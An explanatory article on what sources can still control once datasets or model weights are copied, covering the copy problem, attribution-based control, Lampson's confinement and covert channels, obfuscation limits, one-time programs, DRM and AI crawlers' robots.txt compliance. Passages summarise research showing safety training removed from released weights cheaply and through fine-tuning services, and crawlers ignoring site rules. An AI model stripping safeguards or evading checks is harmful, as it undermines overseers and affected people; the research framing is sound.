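# Controlling how copied data and model weights are used after release

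## What is copied, and what control over it means

Control after release is the problem, in computer security and AI governance, of what a person or organisation can still do about a dataset or AI model once somebody else has a copy. The *source* is the person or organisation that the data or model came from. A *holder* is anyone who has a readable copy on a machine they run. A *release* is any event that gives another party a readable copy, including events the source did not want. Control is difficult because a holder can use the copy for any purpose, even when everyone knows where it came from.

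### Datasets and weights as files

A dataset is a file or a set of files: scans, hospital records, web pages, books. Even the datasets used to train large language models, programs that learn to produce text from enormous amounts of it, take up less room than one might expect. Trask and Strahm's *Unlocking a Million Times More Data for AI* lists the sizes that developers report or outsiders estimate. The largest is 180 terabytes (TB, or trillion bytes), for Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth. These figures are rough. Trask and Strahm assume about six bytes for each token, the word fragment in which developers count training text. *AI's data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a position paper from OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, assumes about five. The 18 trillion tokens used to train Alibaba's Qwen2.5 therefore come to 108 TB at six bytes per token or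 90 TB at five. A few dozen consumer hard drives would hold either amount.

Model weights, also called parameters, are the numbers a model learns in training. The weights and the program that runs them make up the model. The size of the file is the number of parameters times the space each one takes. At 8 bits (one byte) per parameter, a model with one trillion parameters takes up a trillion bytes (1 TB). Models that big are already public. *Kimi-K2* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is a collection of them on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. Its successor has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to the developer's own description, *Kimi K3*. Yet Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, puts the download at only 1.56 TB, because Moonshot stores the parameters at roughly 4 bits each.

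Copying such a file costs almost nothing. Trask and Strahm point out that shops sell a 2 TB memory card the size of a thumbnail. A 1 TB file takes a little over two hours to download at one gigabit per second. Running the model takes much more hardware. iGeeksBlog's *Kimi K3's open weights are here* reports that Moonshot recommends at least 64 accelerators, the specialised chips that do the arithmetic for AI. That limits who can run K3 as Moonshot intends, but not who can keep the file, pass it on or shrink it. Hugging Face already hosts a compressed version by a third party, *Kimi-K3-Cubic-2.5Bit*. Its makers ask for donations because hosting large model files for download worldwide is expensive, but someone who wants a single copy needs only one disk.

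### Two sources with something to share

Suppose an AI developer asks a hospital for 10,000 scans to train a model that finds tumours. At an assumed 100 MB per scan, that is 1 TB of data. The hospital wants better cancer detection, but it doesn't want an insurer to get the scans, or the developer to use them to build another product that the patients never heard of. OpenMined's *Introduction to Attribution-Based Control (ABC)* claims that major medical institutions often decline AI partnerships because of concerns about privacy and control, but it doesn't give a count.

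Suppose a developer has trained a model of one trillion parameters, again a file of about 1 TB, and must decide how to let other people use it. The developer could publish the weights for anyone to download, making the model "open-weight". It could license copies to a few customers. Or it could keep the weights on its own servers and answer requests over a network, which is called hosted access.

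CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* describes a July 2026 letter in which more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers not to prohibit open weights. The companies conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models widen access and let defenders find and repair vulnerabilities. The article also quotes Justin Cappos, a cybersecurity professor at New York University, who compares a model to a helper. Some companies control how you deal with the helper, while others let you take it home and "do whatever you want with" it. He considers the safeguards on a model you take home "effectively meaningless" because you can bypass them.

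### How a copy gets out

Publication is the simplest kind of release, because the source intends everyone to have a copy, as when Moonshot published K3 in July 2026. Theft releases copies that the source intended nobody to have. In August 2026, a hacking group called ExfilSquad claimed responsibility for breaching British government databases. International Business Times UK's *Exfilsquad Dumps 135,000 UK Police Records on Dark Web* (2026) put the total at over 740,000 records from the Police National Legal Database and the Department for Education.

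The hospital is considering something in between, a licensed transfer, in which the source gives a copy to a chosen party under a contract. UK Biobank, a British charity that holds health data on 500,000 volunteers, including medical scans and genetic sequences, has done this for years. It is about the closest real case to the hospital's problem. Scientists at universities and companies can get access under contracts that require them to keep the data secure, according to The Record's *Medical data of 500,000 Britons put up for sale on Chinese website*. Until late 2024, they could download the data to their own systems, according to Arab48's *تسريب بيانات مئات الآلاف من المتطوعين في مشروع الأبحاث الطبية البريطاني* (2026).

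Some researchers then put volunteers' data on the internet by accident. Journals and funders increasingly want researchers to publish the code behind their analyses, and some uploaded the data along with their code to GitHub, a code-sharing site. GeekWeek's *Wyciek danych z UK Biobank. Poufne informacje medyczne w sieci* recounts a *Guardian* investigation that found a file with dated hospital diagnoses for more than 400,000 people, but no names. With one volunteer's consent, the journalists looked for that person's record and found it using a month and year of birth and the details of one major operation. UK Biobank answered that it never gives researchers names or addresses and has no evidence that anyone has identified a participant from its data. It also sent GitHub about 80 legal notices between July and December 2025. Hundreds of code repositories came down, but some of the material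 stayed up elsewhere.

In April 2026, sellers listed UK Biobank data on a Chinese shopping site owned by Alibaba. At least one listing appeared to cover all 500,000 volunteers. AFP's *UK health data of 500,000 people listed for sale in China* (2026) reported that the minister Ian Murray told Parliament three research institutions in China had downloaded the data legitimately. UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* called the incident a clear breach of contract. Alibaba took the listings down, and the charity understood that nobody had bought anything. It suspended the three institutions and the individuals involved. In November, Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reported that UK Biobank would reopen in phases, with closer vetting of researchers and their institutions, more active monitoring and tougher penalties.

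### Access and use, law and technology

UK Biobank controlled *access* to its data. It decided who could have the data, and it had approved the three institutions. It did not control *use*, meaning what people do with a copy once they have it. Better vetting, the remedy Caixin describes, would mostly strengthen control of access. It may well keep out some careless or dishonest applicants, but it would not affect copies that earlier applicants already hold.

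Control can be legal, which penalises misuse afterwards, or technical, which prevents it. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K2, which Willison quotes, is an example of legal control over use. Any company whose product has more than 100 million monthly users, or more than $20 million in monthly revenue, must prominently display the name "Kimi K2" in it, although the weights run equally well if the company leaves the name off.

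*Exploring the Relevance of Data Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for AI Governance Use Cases* (Bluemke, Collins and colleagues, 2023) notes in a footnote that some open-source licences let a developer sue over a forbidden use but do not prevent it, and that the developer may never learn of it. Legal control therefore depends on somebody noticing the misuse, tracing it to a person and reaching that person with a court or a sanction. This can work against a university that wants to keep its access to research data, but it is harder to use against a thief, who signed no contract and may have no known address.

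Technical control can apply to access or to use. The hospital can control access to its scans by encrypting them, but the protection ends when an authorised person decrypts them and saves the result. If the developer hosts its model, it also gets some control over use, because every request passes through its machines and it can refuse requests or close accounts. OpenMined's *Hugging Face had to leave the commercial APIs* contrasts a host, which can restrict or end access, with a developer that published its weights, which cannot retrieve the copies people have downloaded.

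### The copy problem and its relatives

The standard vocabulary for this subject comes from *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020). A party who shares information gives up technical control over every later use of it, though laws and social sanctions may still deter the recipient. Trask and colleagues call this the *copy problem* and trace many of the difficulties they discuss to it. Together with the related problems below, it creates many dilemmas in which either useful but sensitive data goes unused or society is harmed by its misuse.

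Trask and colleagues leave open which uses count as misuse. For that they point to Helen Nissenbaum's work on "contextual integrity", the idea that people mostly want information to flow in ways that suit its setting, and care less about restricting it. A patient, for example, expects a scan to reach a specialist but not an employer. Trask and colleagues ask only how to enforce such an expectation once someone has settled it, and they admit that the same tools could enforce a bad rule just as well.

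Several other problems make the copy problem worse. One is *bundling*, which means that it is often hard to share one piece of information without sharing others. A bar needs to know that a customer is old enough to drink, but the driving licence that proves it also shows a name, an address and an eye colour. The customer couldn't just cut out the date of birth and show that, because the bartender needs the rest of the card to check that the date belongs to the customer. Surveillance video has the same problem. The police may want to know only whether a suspect was in a particular place, but to find out they also watch everyone else who walked past. Trask and colleagues give MRI images as another example, since it is hard to remove the personal information without losing what cancer researchers need.

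Bluemke and colleagues add the *edit problem*. If whoever stores a piece of information changes it before passing it on, the recipient cannot tell. Their example is a customer who receives a copy of a model that has passed an audit and would like to know that it is still the model the auditor examined. Someone holding a copy of the developer's trillion parameters could strip out the safety training and circulate the result under the developer's name.

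The hospital could ask a trusted body to watch what the AI developer does with the scans, but this would put a second organisation in a position to copy them. This is an example of the *recursive oversight problem*: an overseer has to see information to catch its misuse, and can then misuse it too.

OpenMined's position paper describes one more consequence, *use bundling*. One copy serves every purpose, so the source can only accept or refuse all the purposes together. This differs from the bundling of information, because even if the hospital could remove every irrelevant detail from its scans, the developer could still use the remaining pixels to train a tumour detector or any other product. Trask and Strahm add that anyone who buys a dataset gets a copy, and can then resell it or compete for every other use it has. They think this is a large part of why most owners of data do not sell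 at all.

Trask and colleagues assert without proof that the copy problem "can never truly be solved". They add in passing that perhaps nobody should solve it, citing Cory Doctorow, a writer known for opposing digital locks. They think technical tools, alongside legal and social measures, can reduce the harm, and much of their programme is about making sure the other party never needs a copy. For example, a researcher who wants to know how a neural network performs on a hospital's MRI scans needs only the score, which the hospital can compute itself. They call their aim *structured transparency*, which means enabling the uses people have agreed on while preventing all others. It has five components: input privacy, output privacy, input verification, output verification, and governance of the whole process.

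### Attribution-based control

Use bundling is the target of a more ambitious proposal. OpenMined's position paper defines *attribution-based control* by two conditions:

1. The users of an AI system control which data sources they rely on for a prediction.
2. The data sources control which predictions they support.

"Prediction" here means any output of the model. Under such an arrangement, the hospital could let its scans inform an answer to a radiologist but not to an insurer. The radiologist could rely on that hospital and ignore what the model learned from web forums. Both choices require *attribution*, establishing which sources an output depends on. Ordinary training does not preserve this information because it sums the contributions of many sources into shared weights (OpenMined's "addition problem").

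Trask and Strahm stress that attribution-based control is a set of criteria, not a particular technology. The definition varies a little between OpenMined's documents. In the position paper, contributors either support a prediction or decline to. The *Introduction* also counts people who supply computing power or talent as contributors, and under its definition contributors decide *how much* to contribute to each prediction.

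OpenMined, which Trask runs, has a stake in attribution-based control because it builds software for it. *Federating AI with Attribution-Based Control* presents that software: Syft and SyftBox, which form the network; SyftRouter, which applies an owner's rules on the owner's own machine; and a toolkit for programmers. OpenMined's claims about its progress do not quite agree. Trask and Strahm call attribution-based control "an achievable present reality", while the position paper lists three assumptions about separating a model's knowledge by source that still need empirical validation, and OpenMined's 2026 article on Hugging Face says only that it is "now testing" the approach. The more cautious claims are easier to believe. The position paper also acknowledges that tracking sources is not enough by itself, since anyone who has a copy of a model still controls it unilaterally.

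## Why whoever holds a copy can use it for any purpose

Trask and colleagues did not prove that the copy problem is unsolvable, but there is a short argument that it is. Suppose the hospital sends its 10,000 scans to the AI developer on the condition that the developer uses them only to detect tumours.

1. The same pixels serve permitted and forbidden purposes, so somebody or something must check the purpose each time the developer uses the file.
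2. The developer has a readable copy and uses it on its own machines, so an automatic check has to run on those machines.
3. Whoever controls a machine decides which programs run on it. The developer can delete the check, or open the scans with a program that never contained one.

The condition therefore binds the developer only as long as the developer chooses to comply, whether out of honesty or fear of a lawsuit.

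To prevent other uses of the copy, the hospital would have to make it unreadable or ensure that the holder doesn't fully control the machine. Encryption stops helping once the developer decrypts the scans for training. Secure enclaves (parts of a processor that keep their memory hidden from the machine's operator) and hardware locks on model weights take away some of the holder's control. Both need special hardware, so a method that used only software would be much cheaper.

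### A switch for every source

Perhaps the trouble is just that ordinary training mixes the sources together. Take a model that keeps them apart:

$$y = f_0(x) + \sum_i g_i(x)\, f_i(x)$$

Here $x$ is a request, including who is asking and why, and $y$ is the model's output. The term $f_0$ is the part that all sources share, such as the general ability to read an image, and $f_i$ is the part the model learned only from source $i$. The switch $g_i(x)$ is 1 if source $i$ permits this use and 0 otherwise.

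Suppose the output is a score out of 100 for how likely a scan is to show a tumour. The shared part contributes 20 points, our hospital's part 45 and a second hospital's part 10 (these numbers are made up). When a radiologist asks for the score, both hospitals permit the use of their parts, and the score is 75. When an insurer asks about the same scan, our hospital refuses, and the score is 30. Anyone can see that our hospital accounts for exactly 45 points, so attribution is perfect. The file stores the parts separately, and the formula adds them only at the last step.

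If the insurer has a copy of the model, it has all of $f_1$, our hospital's part, because the model needs $f_1$ to answer radiologists. The insurer can replace $g_1(x)$ with 1 and get a score of 75. If $g_1$ reads the user's profession from the request, the insurer can type "radiologist" instead of editing the file. Keeping the sources apart also makes one kind of misuse easier, because the insurer can copy $f_1$ out of the file and use it in another product.

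OpenMined makes the same complaint about models that a developer keeps private. If the developer hosts the model with the switches, the insurer can't change $g_1$, but the developer can.

Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, which changes weights that also do other work, so the safeguard has no single part that can be switched off. Holders of the weights can still undo this training. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) collects several experiments on this. Lermen and colleagues removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2-Chat 70B with less than $200 of computing, and Yang and colleagues needed only about 100 training examples. Llama 2 dates from 2023, so that price is weak evidence of the cost for today's models, but spreading a safeguard across the weights evidently does not by itself make it secure.

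Users can also remove safeguards from a hosted model. Toh and Jain also cite an experiment in which Zhan and colleagues did this to a closed model through its fine-tuning service, which lets customers train the model further on their own examples. Toh and Jain point out that, unlike with a released model, the provider can notice this, cut the customer off and update the safeguards.

### Confining a program while it runs

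Computer scientists have worked on a closely related problem for half a century. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) described a customer who wants to run someone else's program, which he called a service, on confidential data. The *confinement problem* is how the customer can be sure that the service will not pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson noted that a customer can detect a badly performing service from its wrong outputs, but a leak generally leaves no sign.

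Some leaks are obvious. The service might save the data in a file for its owner to collect later. Others are much harder to spot:

- The service can encode data in the bill that it sends, since the owner has to see the bill.
- It can open and close a file while a second program keeps testing whether the file is in use. Each test passes on one bit.
- It can switch between calculating and reading from disk in a pattern, which changes how fast the whole computer runs. Another program can measure the changes and decode them.

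Lampson used the term *covert channels* for routes like the last one, which nobody designed to carry information at all.

Isolating the service from every other program would stop the leaks but isn't practical, because even an innocent request to the operating system can carry a message. Lampson's rules are less strict. Any program that the service calls must also be confined, unless the customer trusts it. The customer must be able to dictate everything the service feeds into the remaining channels, including the bill. The operating system, which he called the supervisor, must enforce this, if necessary by slowing the service down or adding pointless disk reads to mask its pattern of activity. He warned that enforcement could take a lot of resources. A customer who can tolerate a small leak might prefer to limit how fast the covert channels can carry data.

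Confinement depends on a supervisor that the customer trusts. Lampson stressed that confinement is a constraint imposed on a program when it runs, not a property of the program. The hospital can therefore try to confine the developer's program if it runs on the hospital's computers, where the hospital supplies the supervisor. If the scans go to the developer's computers instead, the developer supplies the supervisor, and nothing the hospital writes into the files can change that.

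### Hiding how a program works

A source that can't supervise the machine might instead *obfuscate* the program, scrambling it so that the holder can run it but can't find the check. An obfuscator turns a program $P$ into a scrambled program $O(P)$ that computes the same function. *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (Barak, Goldreich and colleagues, 2010, revised from a 2001 paper) examined a strict standard for obfuscation, under which $O(P)$ must be a "virtual black box". This means that a holder can efficiently work out from $O(P)$ only what they could also have worked out by sending inputs to $P$ on somebody else's machine and reading the outputs.

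They proved that no obfuscator can meet this standard for every program, assuming that some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse. The proof uses something that a holder can do with a program and an outsider can't, which is to feed its code to another program. Take two programs that share two long secret numbers, $a$ and $b$:

- Program $C$ returns $b$ if its input is $a$, and 0 for any other input.
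- Program $D$ takes a program as its input, runs it on $a$, and returns 1 if the result is $b$.

Anyone who has scrambled versions of both can feed $C$ to $D$ and get a 1. Scrambling can't prevent this, because the scrambled $C$ still has to compute the same function. An outsider who can only send inputs would have to guess $a$, and so can't tell $C$ from a program that always returns 0. Barak and colleagues then built single programs with the same weakness. Anyone who holds a version of such a program, however scrambled, can reconstruct the original source code, while an outsider can't learn even one particular bit of it.

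The 2001 theorem does not prove that the holder of a particular model with switches will always find $g_1$, but it does mean that a developer can't rely on a general method to hide it. The paper calls its counterexample "somewhat contrived" and leaves open whether some useful restricted class of programs can be obfuscated. It also proposes weaker standards. Under one of these, *indistinguishability obfuscation*, if two programs compute the same function, nobody can tell which of them the obfuscator started from. *On Best-Possible One-Time Programs* (Gupte, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes this standard as potentially achievable and cites several constructions. An obfuscator that meets it hides as much as any obfuscator could, but the standard doesn't specify how much that is for a given program.

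Perfect obfuscation, if somebody invented it, would help with restrictions that apply to everyone. A holder could not remove a model's refusal to help with bomb-making, because the refusal would be part of the function and there would be no readable weights to edit. Obfuscation could even help with $g_1$, because the program could require, for each request, a permission that the hospital had digitally signed and the holder couldn't forge. But then the hospital would have to consider every request on its own machines, and the holder would no longer be running the check.

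Perfect obfuscation would not stop anyone from copying the program. Barak and colleagues note in a footnote that a holder can always compute $O(P)$, the obfuscated program, from itself. The holder can give a copy to a friend, and both can run it forever. The holder can also get around a limit of 1,000 scans by starting again from a fresh copy, or an expiry date by setting the clock back. Obfuscation can't protect the hospital's scans either, because it works only on programs and the scans are just pixels that the developer has to be able to read.

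### Programs that run only once

To limit the number of runs, the source needs something that the holder can't copy. In *One-Time Programs* (2008), Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum proposed a program that its user can run on only one input. They observed that software alone can't do this, since the user can copy any software and run the copy, so they added a very simple device called a *one-time memory*, which stores two keys, $k_0$ and $k_1$. When the user requests one key, the device outputs it without ever accessing the other, then flips a tamper-proof bit and gives no further output.

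The program itself comes in a scrambled form called a *garbled circuit*, which needs one key for each bit of the input. For each bit, the user takes $k_0$ from that bit's device if the bit is 0, or $k_1$ if it is 1. Together, the keys unlock the computation for that input only. The user can copy the garbled circuit, but to try a different input they would need keys that the devices will no longer release.

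Goldwasser and colleagues deliberately kept the one-time memory simple. They considered a fully shielded processor that would decrypt and run the program internally, but rejected it as too complex. The processor would use its secret key in every step, so one leak would break the whole scheme. A one-time memory only has to protect the keys it never reads and prevent anyone from resetting a single bit, which can be public.

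Even so, nobody seems to have a secure one-time memory. A blog post also called *One-Time Programs* (2022) explains that the hardware the theory requires does not exist, and describes an attempt to use hardware already in phones and cloud services instead. According to a review of the field, *Quantum cryptography beyond key distribution* (2024), it is still unclear how to build a one-time memory securely without quantum technology. The basic design also needs one device per bit, so analysing a 100 MB scan, which has 800 million bits, would take 800 million devices for a single use.

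### Quantum states as uncopyable programs

Files are easy to copy because reading a file leaves it unchanged. But by the *no-cloning theorem*, no machine can copy an arbitrary unknown quantum state, and measuring a state can destroy information in it. *Quantum One-Time Programs, Revisited* (2024) explains that these properties raised the hope that a source could encode a program in a quantum state and do without special memory devices.

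The hope fails for any program that always gives the same output for the same input. Gupte and colleagues trace this result to a 2013 paper by Broadbent, Gutoski and Stebila. If the output is certain in advance, reading it barely disturbs the state. The user can read the answer, run the computation backwards to restore the state, and try another input. One example is a tumour detector that always gives the same verdict on the same scan.

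One-time schemes work better for programs with random outputs, and researchers have built them for some, such as programs that produce digital signatures. Language models usually produce random outputs too, but Gupte and colleagues warn that if some piece of information is the same in every possible output, a version of the same attack can extract it for many inputs. If a chatbot words its reply differently each time but always names the same drug, the attack would presumably extract the drug's name.

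In 2026 they proved, under an assumption about which problems are hard for quantum computers, that no general method can turn every randomised program into the one-time version that leaks least. For a narrower class of programs, which come with a way to test their own quantum state, they constructed one-time programs with the best possible security. That construction assumes an idealised setting in which users can query certain functions but never see inside them. They suggest a way to avoid relying on this setting, but have not completed it.

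Another approach is to build the one-time memory itself from quantum states. This too is impossible in general, for much the same reason, so researchers assume some limit on the attacker. *Quantum One-Time Memories from Stateless Hardware* (2025) combines quantum states with trusted hardware that keeps no record of earlier queries, and assumes that the attacker can't send the hardware quantum queries. Chen, Liu and Wei (2026), in *Beyond NISQ Assumptions*, manage without trusted hardware. Their scheme works roughly as follows:

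1. The sender writes random strings into groups of qubits (quantum bits), using one of two incompatible measurement settings for each string. Strings in one setting unlock message 0, and strings in the other unlock message 1.
2. The receiver picks a message and measures everything in the matching setting. This ruins the strings for the other message.
3. The sender also supplies a tag for each string, computed with a public scrambling function. The receiver uses the tags to find out which of the measured strings are correct.

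The sender provides tags instead of a list of settings because a receiver who knew the settings beforehand could measure each string correctly and read both messages. The security proof assumes that an attacker can put only ordinary inputs into the scrambling function, not quantum superpositions of many inputs. Chen and colleagues think this assumption may remain reasonable even for early quantum computers that correct their own errors. If attackers' machines later gain this ability, a token stored until then might no longer be secure.

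For $n$ strings of $\ell$ qubits each, they bound the attacker's advantage by $(n+3)(3/4)^n$, as long as the attacker makes fewer than $2^{\ell/2-1}$ queries to the scrambling function. With $n$ and $\ell$ both at 100, the advantage stays below one in 10 billion if the attacker makes fewer than about 560 trillion queries. But each one-time memory then takes 10,000 qubits, so the 800 million memories needed for a single scan would take 8 trillion qubits. The 2024 review reports experimental demonstrations of one-time programs for the four functions that turn one bit into one bit, though these programs have some chance of giving a wrong answer.

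*Quantum copy-protection* is meant to let the holder run a program many times but not make a second working copy. Gupte and colleagues cite a 2024 result by Broadbent, Karvonen and Lord, who showed that for some specially defined problems, no efficient strategy of a certain kind can split a quantum program into two that are both useful. *Towards Simple and Useful One-Time Programs in the Quantum Random Oracle Model* (2026) cites a scheme for one particular family, "compute-and-compare" programs, which calculate a value and report whether it matches a secret target, much like a password check. These results are very far from protecting a model with a trillion parameters. Even if copy-protection worked perfectly for such a model, it would limit how many people could run it at once but not what they used it for, so an insurer with the only copy could still ask it anything.

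### What digital rights management showed

The film, music and software industries could not wait for one-time memories. They sold millions of copies to people they did not trust, and relied on *digital rights management* (DRM), technology that tries to enforce a licence on the customer's own device. The customer receives an encrypted file and a licence with terms such as "play once" or "play on these three machines". The DRM system has to stop the customer from removing the encryption and passing the file on, cloning the player onto another machine, breaking the terms, or separating them from the file.

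Four Microsoft researchers assessed the results in 2002. Biddle, England and colleagues, in *The Darknet and the Future of Content Distribution*, used "darknet" to mean all the ways in which people share digital content, from swapping discs to file-sharing networks. They made three assumptions:

1. Some fraction of users will obtain any widely distributed item in a form they can copy.
2. People will copy an item if they can and if it interests them.
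3. Fast connections link these people to one another.

One skilled person is therefore enough to defeat a protection system. Once that person removes the protection and shares the result, anyone else can download it without any skill. If the developer published the model with switches, one person could likewise set every $g_i$ to 1 and upload the new version.

Copy protection becomes even weaker if the method of attack spreads as well as the content. Biddle and colleagues called this "break once, break everywhere". Their main example was the scrambling system for DVDs. Once people had worked out how to defeat it, the code for doing so spread through websites, newsgroups and even T-shirts, although American law in principle made it a crime to develop such tools. Biddle and colleagues also observed that people had broken every software copy-protection system deployed up to then. They thought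 software should have been easier to protect, since a program only has to resist tampering, whereas a protected film also requires the player to keep a secret.

Protection also made songs less useful, so honest customers paid for something worse than what pirates got for free. Biddle and colleagues concluded that a seller would probably make more money without it. But they still saw some value in DRM. DVDs sold far better than the industry had expected, even though their scrambling had been broken. DRM systems typically went unbroken for months or years, although mostly on content that few people wanted to steal. And if people share only within small, isolated groups, even weak protection works well, because an unprotected copy does not spread far.

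Transfer speed was another obstacle in 2002, when most home users had 56-kilobit-per-second modems. At that speed, a 1 TB file would take four and a half years to download rather than a couple of hours. All three darknet assumptions now hold for an open-weight model, and no hackers are needed because the developer supplies the readable copy.

The hospital's situation is less clear-cut. Biddle and colleagues were writing about mass-market goods sold to thousands or millions of practically anonymous buyers, and they explicitly excluded personal, industrial and military secrets. The hospital is dealing with one known company under contract. But a data source can become more like a mass-market seller as it approves more recipients. UK Biobank vetted its researchers, and the data still ended up on GitHub and a shopping site.

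### What a holder can do and what most holders will do

The argument that whoever holds a copy can use it for any purpose is about what holders are able to do. It doesn't imply that most of them will misuse their copies, or that all of them will find misuse easy.

Some people who hold a copy lack the computing power to use it, as would most people who could store Kimi K3. This is a real barrier, but they can overcome it by renting machines, using a compressed version or waiting for hardware to get cheaper. It hardly protects the hospital's scans, because an ordinary computer can display them.

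A holder may also depend on the source for updates, since a downloaded model doesn't get the improvements that a hosted one can receive every month. A company that wants the next version, or a university that wants next year's data, has a good reason to stay on friendly terms with the source, but this reason doesn't apply to holders who want nothing more from it.

Some information, such as share prices and traffic reports, loses most of its value quickly. Satellite broadcasters changed their encryption keys every few seconds so that a stolen key soon became worthless, though Biddle and colleagues thought that fast sharing could threaten even this. Medical data stay useful for longer, because a person's genome stays much the same for life and a ten-year-old diagnosis may still interest an insurer.

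Biddle and colleagues expected companies mostly to obey the law and to police their own networks. Legal threats shut down the early music sites, which were hosted on university and company servers, and lawsuits effectively closed Napster, a file-sharing service that depended on a central index. But Biddle and colleagues could hardly imagine how anyone would detect and prosecute encrypted sharing among friends.

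A source should take less comfort from all this if a single holder can do the damage. If the developer mainly worries that large companies will sell its model without paying, it only needs most of them to comply, and a licence may be enough. If it worries that somebody will remove the safety training and share the result, even one holder doing so is too many. The hospital has both worries. It can probably deter the AI developer from building a second product in breach of the contract, but it can't undo the damage if a single employee puts the scans online.

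So when a source is offered a remedy, whether a contract, a file format or a new kind of chip, it should ask who runs the check and what stops them from skipping it.

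## Limiting how many copies are made

A source that limits copies runs the check itself before making each one, so the recipient can't skip it. This doesn't affect copies already released, but it lowers the chance that another reaches someone who will misuse it.

### How the risk grows with each holder

Suppose each of $n$ holders has a probability $p$ of leaking its copy in a given year, and that one holder's leak makes another's neither more nor less likely. The chance that nobody leaks is $(1-p)^n$, so the chance of at least one leak is

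$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If $p$ is 1%, giving the scans to one AI developer exposes the hospital to a 1% risk of a leak each year. With 50 recipients the annual risk is 39.5%, and with 500 it is 99.3%. To keep it below 5%, the hospital could approve at most five recipients. The risk also grows the longer a developer keeps the scans. A single developer that keeps them for 20 years has an 18.2% chance of leaking them at some point.

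The 1% is made up, and real holders differ in risk. Suppose 50 recipients have an average risk of 1%, but 49 are careful, with a risk of 0.5% each, and one is careless, with a risk of 25.5%. The chance of a leak is 41.7%, close to the original figure, but the hospital could cut it to 21.8% by turning down the careless applicant. Vetting can therefore reduce the risk more than a lower limit on the number of recipients, if the hospital can tell which applicant is careless.

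Assuming that holders leak independently is a bigger problem. Holders often use the same software, sign the same contract and work under the same pressures. When UK Biobank's data ended up on GitHub, many researchers had made the same mistake under the same pressure to publish their code. Suppose the hospital doesn't know whether its standard contract works well, giving every recipient a 0.1% risk, or badly, giving every recipient a 1.9% risk. If the two are equally likely, the average risk is still 1%, but the chance of at least one leak among 500 recipients is 69.7%, compared with 99.3% if each had an independent 1% risk. Shared weaknesses make a year with no leaks more likely, but also a year in which many copies leak.

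The formula can also underestimate the risk. A thief who wants the scans will probably try the worst-protected holder first, and more valuable data attract more thieves, so $p$ isn't fixed. And $n$ may be larger than the source thinks, because a recipient can pass the file to a contractor or a new subsidiary without telling anyone.

### Asking crawlers to stay away

Anyone who puts data on the open web gives a copy to every visitor. The visitors include *crawlers*, programs that download pages in bulk. AI companies use crawlers to collect training data, build search indexes and fetch a page when a user asks about it.

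A website can use robots.txt, a text file at the top level of the site, to state which crawlers it wants. Calvano (2025), in *AI Bots and Robots.txt*, dates the practice to 1994. A newspaper that wants to stay out of OpenAI's training data can list the pages that GPTBot, the crawler OpenAI uses to collect that data, should not visit. In July 2025, almost 21% of the 1,000 most popular sites had rules for GPTBot. OpenMined's *Why Blocking, Licensing & Pay-to-Access Are Insufficient* claims that 89% of domains, or about 5.6 million websites, block it. The 89% figure can't be true of the web as a whole, since one of OpenMined's sources covers about 140 million websites, and 5.6 million is only 4% of those.

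A robots.txt file is a request and does not block crawlers. The most detailed counts of how often crawlers ignore it come from TollBit, which charges AI crawlers on behalf of publishers and so gains if publishers decide that robots.txt doesn't work. According to TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2025), 3.3% of AI bot requests bypassed robots.txt in the last quarter of 2024 and 13.26% did in the second quarter of 2025. Digiday's *In Graphic Detail*, citing a later edition, reported 30% for the last quarter of 2025. For ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages when somebody asks ChatGPT a question, the figure was 42%.

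These numbers appear to be shares of all AI bot requests, including requests to pages that allowed the bot, so they don't measure how often crawlers disobey when told to stay away. TollBit also counts every visit to a forbidden page as a bypass, but some AI companies dispute that robots.txt applies to every visit. Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Says Robots.txt May Not Apply To ChatGPT's Fetch Bot* reports OpenAI's view that the rules may not apply to ChatGPT-User because a person asked for the page. Perplexity, which runs an AI search engine, generally ignores the file for the same reason. Anthropic says that all three of its bots obey it.

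Part of the rise from 13% to 30% may therefore come from a change in why the bots were visiting. Between those two quarters, by TollBit's count, visits to collect training data fell by around 15% and visits to answer users' questions rose by around 33%. A publisher that objects only to training has less reason to be alarmed by the rise.

TollBit can count only the bots it recognises. Some AI browsers look like Chrome in a website's records, so their visits to forbidden pages are missing from the total. A program can also use the name of a well-behaved crawler, which makes the company that runs that crawler appear to have broken the rules.

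The newest figures don't show whether compliance is getting better or worse. In the first half of 2026, about 15% of the AI page-fetchers that TollBit identified on European sites reached pages the sites had disallowed. This can't be compared directly with the earlier 30%, which used a different measure and a different group of sites. The median European site had its instructions ignored nearly three times as often as North American sites did, according to Digiday's *European publishers are getting hit harder by AI bot scraping, report finds*. However, only 456 of the 3,906 publishers in that analysis were European, and Cloudflare, which handles traffic for many websites, does not see European publishers getting more bot requests than North American ones.

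### Blocking crawlers at the server

Publishers can also control access technically, by having their servers refuse to send a page. The server, or a company such as Cloudflare that screens requests for it, checks where a request comes from and what the visitor claims to be before responding or refusing.

In July 2026, Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* (2026) introduced separate controls for search crawlers, training crawlers and agents. For domains that joined after 15 September, Cloudflare by default blocks training crawlers and agents on pages with adverts, but allows search crawlers. Cloudflare's *Block AI Bots* treats a crawler used for both search and training as a training crawler, and blocks it wherever the customer blocks training. This keeps companies from getting around the block by combining the two, and gives them a reason to use separate crawlers.

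OpenAI, Anthropic and Amazon already use separate crawlers for search and training, according to Help Net Security's *Half the AI bot traffic hammering your website comes from Meta* (2026). A newspaper can therefore refuse to supply training data and still appear in AI search, as long as the crawlers give their real names. OpenMined argues that publishers have no way to distinguish between the two uses. This is true after access, because both crawlers download the same text and only the company's own policy prevents it from training on what the search crawler collected.

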